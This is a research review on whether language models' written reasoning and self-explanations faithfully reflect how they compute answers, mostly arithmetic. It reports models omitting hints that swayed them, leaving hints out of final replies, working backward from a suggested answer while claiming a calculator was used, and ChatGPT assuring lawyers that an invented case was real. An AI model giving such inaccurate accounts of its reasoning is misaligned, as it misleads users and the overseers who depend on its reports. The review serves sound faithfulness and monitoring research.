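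Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of error. These shares are misleading for arithmetic. In multistep arithmetic, changed numbers propagated 46 percentage points more often than false statements, but those cases are a small part of the 28,584 continuations used to calculate the shares. Whether an error carries through to a numerical answer depends both on how hard the calculation is for the model and on whether the error is in a number that the next step needs.

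A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. Changed numbers propagated in about 12% of cases on GSM8K and about 78% in multistep arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which developers trained to reason at length before answering, propagated far fewer errors (5.1% on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard). Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior that the model acquired in training. But they corrupted only the steps after its long thinking passage, which may already have contained the answer.

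The boundary between bypass and self-correction is much less certain than the propagation rates. A language model judge sorted the continuations, and when Jia and Mu reworded its instructions, the share of non-propagating cases it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations always agreed on whether the error had propagated, and they found more bypass and less self-correction than the judge had. They also found that automatic scoring had marked some correct answers in BIG-Bench Hard as wrong, which inflated the propagation rate for that benchmark. On a random sample, they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The result for multistep arithmetic should be more reliable because a program can compare whole numbers exactly, although the human check did not include it.

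As Jia and Mu acknowledge, corruption tests have a more basic limit. The tests show whether the text constrains the answer, but not whether it describes the internal computation. A model that bypasses a corrupted average may have calculated the correct average within its layers. The original working would then have been an accurate description, even though the answer didn't depend on it. Bypass also doesn't show that the answer is independent of the working as a whole. If the model continues with "x = 2 × 4", it has written the correct average back into the text, and the answer may well depend on it there.

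### When the intermediate results appear

If a model solves a problem before it starts to write, its hidden states should already contain some trace of the answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces with *probes*, small models trained to predict a quantity from hidden states. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where every value is a single digit. The model's working gave B = 5 first, then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and each position in the text.

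In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe could read B, the simpler intermediate result, before the working began in 50.5% of problems, but could read A, the final answer, in only 17.9%. Six of the nine models in the study scored 17.8% or 17.9% for A at this point, which suggests that a probe gets this score by always choosing the most common digit. The final answer was therefore not readable in advance. During the working, the figures for both A and B rose to at least 97%, usually a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe could read its value reliably at any point, so the model seems not to have worked it out.

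An earlier version of the same study, posted in April 2025 (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It reported that probes could read one-step results like B before the working with 99.7% accuracy. On that evidence, the model solved the easy parts before writing them down. Kudo and colleagues don't explain the change, but the likely reason is how they tested the probes. In the published version, the test problems contain no sums from the training problems, while the April version doesn't mention separating them this way.

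The separation matters because only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits give a single-digit result of zero or more, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. Without it, a probe could learn that 2, 3 and a plus sign go with 5, and then output 5 whether or not the model had done the addition. The published figure is therefore more trustworthy, though it could be too low, because a model might hold the result in a form that a simple probe can't carry over to new sums.

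Kudo and colleagues also tested what the answer depends on. They copied hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to fit the first problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, it often did when they replaced states at the relevant lines of the working, but seldom when they replaced states at the question. Each number depended mainly on the most recent line that gave a value it needed. They held the text of the working fixed during these runs, so the result shows that the answer came from the working rather than directly from the question. The result doesn't show how the model arrived at the working, which they explicitly leave out of scope.

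These problems look easier than GSM8K, on which Gemma bypassed nearly every error. The two findings are probably compatible because Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, which allowed it to put the correct value back into the text, whereas Kudo and colleagues let it produce only the next token. Their problems also came with three worked examples in a fixed format, which may have encouraged the model to work line by line.

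Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that chat models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The type of task seems to explain why this differs from the arithmetic results. Kudo and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment by Cox, probes could predict the answers to questions about sport, which a model can answer from memory, but did poorly on a logical deduction task. Cox's 2025 post on that experiment, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, also cites a 2023 finding by Gao that some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after a number in their working was changed by up to 3.

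Whether written working changes a model's internal computation may also depend on the model's size. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of internal features from runs on GSM8K with written working into runs without it. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

### Influences that the working leaves out

An answer can follow from the working and still depend partly on something the working omits. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a complete explanation should include the hint.

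Turpin and colleagues made this kind of experiment well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever option they had chosen.

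In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how two models trained to reason at length responded to hints. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes how the researchers gave the models hints that pointed to wrong answers, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had swayed the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights and 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, including 198 graduate-level science questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

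On average, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often. The rate also varied widely by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposed leaked answer key, 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

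These rates are much higher than Chen's, but the two aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Judging the same responses differently raised Young's average from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact percentage therefore means little on its own, but in both studies DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge an influential hint in at least a quarter of cases.

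The hint also appeared much more often in the model's long reasoning than in the reply that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning passages and 28.6% of the final replies mentioned it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a scientist who reads only the final reply will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

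None of these experiments asked for a free-form numerical answer, and deliberately misleading hints are unusual in scientific work. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Working that omits a hint is incomplete, but the steps it does show may still have contributed to the answer. However, a result that Young cites suggests that models mention helpful information even less often than harmful information. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A published value that a scientist pastes into a question is normally meant to help.

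### A derivation worked backwards from the answer

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solved a trigonometry problem that ended by multiplying a cosine by 5. Researchers had suggested to the model that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps in which the cosine came to 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Barez and colleagues report that the internal trace showed the model working backward from the suggestion. It had divided 4 by 5 and written the result, 0.8, as if it were the value of the cosine.

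*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* adds that the suggested answer was wrong, and reports that when no answer was suggested, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace showed that it had guessed. The problem was too hard for the model in both versions, and the text hid this by describing a step that never took place.

A corruption test could easily miss this. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3, and the working would appear to control the answer. The last multiplication may indeed depend on the written cosine, but the earlier claim about where the cosine came from is false. Changing the later text can't reveal that, but changing the suggested answer could. If the written cosine changes from 0.8 to 0.6 when the suggestion changes from 4 to 3, the model isn't calculating a cosine.

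This is a realistic risk in scientific use, because people often ask a model to check a value they have already worked out. The model may build its derivation from that value, and the user may then mistake the match for independent confirmation.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in a model's working without editing the text. At every step, they made the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step a after the text s is its *advantage*:

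A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the step is included. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The chance didn't change after the first check. During the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

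Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's working were consequential when its extended thinking mode was turned off. The working for difficult competition problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step, while the working for GSM8K problems did so less often. This fits the effect of difficulty in the corruption tests.

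A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If the model writes "The average is 2" in all 50 runs, that line doesn't change the chance of reaching 8, even if the multiplication depends on it. Du and colleagues recognise this, but it weakens one of their conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. But each of those runs still included written working, so the model may have become more reliable at carrying it out.

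Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Random choices would score about 0.02, and a perfect reader would score roughly 0.5 to 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best general-purpose model scored about one-ninth of a perfect reader's score. Models trained specifically for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. The test did not include human experts, who might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the steps that look decisive in a correct solution are the ones that made the difference.

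By the same measure, a suggested answer can make the working almost irrelevant. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Without a suggested answer, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step. With a suggestion, only 15% did, because the outcome was nearly certain before the reasoning began.

### The dispute over written reasoning as explanation

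Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that nobody should treat it as an explanation without further checks. Besides omitted hints and the backwards cosine, they cite silent corrections. For example, a model might miscalculate the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer from the model's.

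They also argue that many researchers rely on written reasoning more than the evidence justifies. In their sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%. A language model did most of the classification from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate. The first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported about 25%.

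The most important reply is that on a sufficiently hard problem, the model can't reach the answer without writing out its working, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues discuss this view, which they associate with Emmons and colleagues among others, and accept that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. In the current version of their paper, they also recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring, whereas in the 2025 abstract they mentioned only its benefits for communication. Incomplete text can still help a monitor if it sometimes reveals a problem.

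The evidence on arithmetic supports the view that written working helps produce the answer. In multistep arithmetic, corrupting a number in the working usually led to a wrong answer, and in the problems that Kudo and colleagues set, the values became readable from the model's internal states as it wrote them. But text that helps produce an answer may not accurately explain how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, helped models solve problems, particularly after training designed for this, though Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit in a model without that training. Words can likewise help a model calculate without describing the calculation.

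Results so far don't clearly support some researchers' expectation that the problem will fade as models improve. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks, and Young found almost no relationship between faithfulness and model size. Training for faithful reasoning is not a simple remedy either. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that answers were still often independent of the written reasoning.

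Others object that faithfulness is too strict a standard because people also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. Barez and colleagues answer that we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's account without checking it. They add that researchers can inspect a model's internal states, which makes a higher standard feasible. The second point is weaker in practice because most scientists can't access the internal states of the models they use.

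Written reasoning is also informative on hard problems only up to some level of difficulty. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine even with written working, and invented a value. A model is most likely to compute its answer through written working when it can do the calculation with written steps but not without them. Which calculations meet that condition differs between models. The same kinds of changed numbers in GSM8K problems misled Llama-3.1-8B about three times as often as Gemma-2-9B, which was much more accurate on those problems to begin with. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than about 9 billion parameters. Far more capable models can probably do longer calculations without writing them out, so a calculation that requires written working in a small model may not require it in a current one.

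## Can a model say afterwards how it computed a number?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku explains its addition of 36 and 59 by the method children learn at school, but researchers who traced its computation found that it works out the sum's rough size and last digit separately. Training can teach models to report some facts about themselves accurately, but the experiments that show this concern decisions, internal features and factual questions, not arithmetic.

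### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model computed the sum. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's layers. Its 30 million *features* are units that each become active on one kind of input, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To see what each arithmetic feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

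The map for 36 + 59 has two main paths. In the path for approximate size, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in an addition table and activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path could give the answer alone, because a sum near 92 might be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 might be 85 or 105. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

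When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The map shows no carrying. The explanation partly matches the traced computation, because both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But in the method the model described, the carried 1 raises the tens digit from 8 to 9, whereas in the traced computation the approximate path determines the tens digit. The explanation is plausible, correct and solution-consistent, but at best partly faithful.

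Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in the conversation, in case the model had added differently there than when given the bare sum, and found the same kinds of features. An intervention in another context also supports the last-digit path. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

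Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The readable network also only approximates the original, so the method could miss a carrying step. Such a step is unlikely to be the main way the model gets the answer, since the two traced paths are enough to produce it.

If the model had written the same steps before its answer, it could have read the digits of 95 from them. It wrote them afterwards, so they describe a calculation that it can do but didn't need to do to get the answer.

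### Why the explanation follows the textbook

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. A model learns to predict the text after a question such as "How did you get that?" by imitating explanations that people have written, which for two-digit sums usually describe carrying. Text such as "36 + 59 = 95" contains the answer but not the steps, so training rewards any internal procedure that makes 95 more probable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as having to learn this arithmetic directly, without hints from human explanations.

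As with the solver that Negrini and colleagues built, nothing in this training compares the explanation with the computation. An accurate description of the two paths would probably have increased the loss, because hardly anyone describes adding two numbers that way. Later training on people's ratings of replies is unlikely to correct the mismatch, because someone who checks the steps will find them correct and cannot see that the model did something else.

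Publishing the experiment has made it harder to repeat, because newer models have probably trained on accounts of it. If a newer model replied that it estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit, it could also be reciting text from its training data.

### Rotations, rules and a shared addition module

An explanation that is false of one model may be true of another, so it matters whether other models add in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more geometric procedure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, the part of the hidden state that represents a number a is approximately a combination of the following values:

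a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. The plain a term increases with the number, which stretches the circles into a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
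|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle (T = 100) would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart on the circles for T = 10 and T = 2, where they are 36° and 180° apart.

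To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, then replaced the hidden state for one of its numbers with the helix version of a different number. If the model uses the helix, this should raise the score of the answer to the new sum. The score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the whole hidden state and 6.13 when they copied only the nine directions in which the states vary most. The helix also has nine values, so it captures what matters for addition better than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

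They also worked out the order of the steps in GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings both numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that it relies on identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but have not shown this. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, so rotation may be only one of several methods that Llama uses.

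The year before, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and found that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that individual neurons implement, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to any subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because many of these rules favour it at once.

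Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy fits their account, in which several unrelated rules support each answer. But they defined the types of rules after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

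*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) describes some of these neurons in a way that brings the two accounts closer together. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month.

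Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each handling one circle. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of 6 + 8 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The groups compute in parallel the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Together with the results from the larger circles, these remainders identify 14. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

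Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds to odd sums as one rule in the bag, while Feucht and colleagues count it as part of the circle for T = 2. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem, at least for addition. Nikankin and colleagues also examined subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so an account of addition doesn't establish how these models do other arithmetic. The helix likewise explained less in some of the other tasks Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

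Claude's last-digit path does the same job as the circle for T = 10, and its approximate path resembles the rules for ranges of results. It's hard to tell how far the resemblance goes, because Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model with a different method. Other models may work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position, which seems closer to the school method. In a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained on arithmetic, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) found that a probe could read the last digit of each input but barely read the last digit of their sum. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

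The words "I added the ones first" might therefore be partly faithful for a model that handles digits separately, even though they are wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The question about months also shows how an accurate explanation could help a user. Llama-3.1-8B often fails when the count runs past December. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the hidden state into an addition problem still gave the correct sum, 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, a user given a faithful explanation would learn that the addition was right and that the error came in converting 30 to a month. If the explanation listed the months one by one, the user would look for a counting mistake that never happened.

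### Can an explanation draw on the earlier computation?

Sarkar argues that language models cannot explain themselves, which would rule out a model reporting afterwards how it computed a number. In Sarkar's view, a real explanation of the mechanism must draw on facts about the earlier run, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the values inside the network during that run). Sarkar assumes that the run that writes the explanation has no access to these facts, and calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

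The claim about access is right for the training data and the parameters, which a model can't look up while it writes, but wrong for many of the activations, because attention can read hidden states from earlier positions. In the standard equations that Kantamneni and Tegmark write out, attention's contribution in each layer depends on the previous layer's hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B answers "February" and then starts to explain. As it writes each word, layer 19 can read layer 18's hidden state at the position that produced "February", which includes the 14.

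This access has limits. A hidden state contains the combined output of many neurons, not a list of which ones were active. Only higher layers can read a layer's output, which leaves fewer steps for turning it into words. The states must also still exist, so if a user pastes the answer into a different model, that model has only the text. If the same model reads the same conversation again, it recomputes the same states, because each token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. But if a chat service removes long reasoning from the conversation before the next question, the states computed for that reasoning are lost.

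When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it could therefore access the hidden states that both paths had contributed to, but its training had done little to make it use them. Sarkar also cites several experiments in which models failed to explain their output accurately. These failures show that such explanations are unreliable, but they don't rule out accurate ones.

What a chat system should tell its users depends on whether models cannot explain how they computed an answer or usually do not. Sarkar proposes that the system call itself "incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offer arguments for and against its answer. The arguments are useful, but the disclaimer would be false for a model that had learned to report something about itself. Sarkar still has good reason to worry. Two New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real, and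 it assured them that it was. Similarly, a user who asks a model whether it really carried the 1 only gets more text from the same source.

### What counts as reporting a mechanism?

At least three different abilities can produce an accurate statement about a calculation. A model can describe carrying because it knows a standard method of addition. It can correctly say that it would answer 95 because it can predict its own output. The third ability is reporting the mechanism it used. To do this, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to describe the approximate path and the last-digit path, and its description would have to result from those paths having been active during the calculation.

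Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, explain why a model's ability to predict its own output doesn't show that it knows how it computes that output. In an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack. But it could succeed by working out the answer internally and then reporting the requested fact about it. For example, a model asked whether its answer to 36 + 59 would be odd could compute 95 internally and reply "yes" without representing anything about how it had added the numbers.

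### Training models to explain internal features and interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing reports of a mechanism. They used established methods to find facts about a model's internals, trained models to state those facts in words, and tested the models on new cases. The three tasks were to describe what kind of input activates a given internal feature, to predict the effect of replacing part of a hidden state, and to predict the effect of removing part of the input.

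For the second task, the researchers replaced a hidden state from one input, such as "Paris is the capital of", with one from another, such as "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. For the third task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and recorded what the model would answer without it. The table shows how often each model got the complete result right when explaining Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

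| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen3-8B without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a hidden state | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B matters because a model could learn general patterns in how language models behave. Qwen3-8B did better at explaining itself, which suggests that it also used information specific to its own internals. The researchers chose questions so that removing the hint changed the model's answer on about half of them, but the untrained version predicted a change on only 8.6%. These results fit the experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted influential hints, and show that training can reduce the problem, at least for a fixed type of question.

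In the feature-description task, the model to be explained was Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model rated how similar the descriptions were to reference descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 76.2 when describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 after the same kind of training. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best, and copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

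Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access", but closely related models can share it. Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the same features. Li and colleagues also found that explanations improve as the hidden states of the explaining model and the explained model become more alike. A model seems to describe itself well largely because the explainer and the explained represent information in the same way, so a related model with similar representations can do much the same.

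The tasks are also narrower than explaining an answer. The researchers asked the model about a particular feature or hidden state, so it didn't have to work out which ones had produced a result. A model could also predict the effect of removing a hint by answering the question without it, which requires only the ability to predict an output. The test with replaced hidden states comes closest to testing knowledge of the mechanism, because the outcome depends on a particular layer and position.

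Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking, none of the models explained itself. This method is useful for studying an existing model, but the training also changes the copy, so its reports may not describe how the copy itself now computes. They recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Reports of numerical decision weights

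A model can also report numbers that describe how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose as 100 imaginary agents would. One agent always chose between condos, another between refrigerators, and so on. Each agent had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and preferred the option with the higher score:

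score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Each w is a weight, and each o is an attribute's value on a common scale. For example, an agent might have a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for size. On these two attributes alone, a condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.2 for size scores 72 − 8 = 64, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4, so the agent chooses the first. The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights.

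The researchers then gave the models new choices and calculated the weights that best accounted for their decisions. They asked each model in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute, so it could not infer the weights by looking back at its choices. Common sense wouldn't help much either, since a random weight is as likely to favour a small condo as a large one.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the original models, which had not learned the agents' preferences and served as a control, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models could therefore report some of what they had learned. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, so a single reported weight could easily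 mislead a user.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about choices that the earlier training had not covered, such as which of two cereals the fictional character Jean Valjean would prefer. For these existing preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is the most encouraging result for self-explanation because the researchers had not instilled these preferences. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people's reports was about 0.80.

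Even so, an accurate weight may not describe how the model makes a choice. Researchers calculate the weights from the model's choices over many cases, so the weights summarise its behaviour. The same weights could fit a model that multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results, or one that applies a large collection of rules whose combined effect looks like a weighted sum.

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training on an agent's choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models to describe the agent in matching terms. They don't claim that the models look inward. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) also trained preferences into a model and asked about them in a separate conversation. It found that faithful reports emerged much later in training than the preferences did. If accurate reports were an automatic side effect of learning a preference,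 the two would probably appear at about the same time. The delay also means that a model can behave consistently for a long stretch of training while still describing that behaviour wrongly. A later section covers the study's proposed test of whether a report and a behaviour share an internal cause.

A similar experiment with arithmetic would need more than accurate descriptions of a general method, because a model could learn to recite "I estimate the size and look up the last digit" for every sum. Questions about months would make a better test. After each answer, researchers could ask Llama-3.1-8B for the intermediate sum and compare its reply with the sum they recover from layer 18. The comparison would be informative only when the internal sum is wrong, because a faithful report would then contain the error, while a model that redid the addition correctly would report the right number.

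## Does the law a model states match the numbers it gives?

A single answer rarely shows which law a model follows, because many laws can give the same number. With a few hundred answers, a scientist can look for a formula that fits them all and compare it with the law in the explanation. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a network predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but the forces it gave did not resemble those given by Newton's law of gravitation. That network doesn't write text, but language models can state a rule that contradicts their own predictions, or state the right rule and fail to apply it.

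### Fitting a formula to a model's numbers

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It varies both the form of the formula and its constants, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in a fixed form, such as a and b in s = a·u_left + b·u_right. Symbolic regression builds candidate formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition and cosine, keeps those that fit best, alters them and repeats, favoring short formulas.

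The model from earlier finds the speed of a Burgers shock by halving the left-hand value, but explains that a shock moves at the average of the two values. For jumps from 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, it gives speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, whereas the averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 2. With enough of these answers, the search would return s = u_left/2, which contradicts the explanation. But if every jump in the sample went down to 0, both formulas would fit equally well. The sample therefore has to vary every quantity in the stated law, and a later section explains how to plan this.

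A mismatch like this shows that the stated law doesn't accurately describe how the model got its answers. A match is weaker evidence that the model used the law, since answers looked up in a stored table of averages would match it too.

A formula fitted to one part of a network reveals more about the computation than a formula fitted to the network's outputs. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a software demonstration, reproduces a 2020 experiment by Cranmer and colleagues on simulated particles. One component of their network handles the interaction between a pair of particles, and a formula fitted to that component can recover the true force between them. A *transformer*, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models, has no component reserved for forces, so a researcher who doesn't know which part to examine has to fit a formula to the outputs.

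### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to 10 planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions.

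The network's predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the true positions. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that no planet moved.

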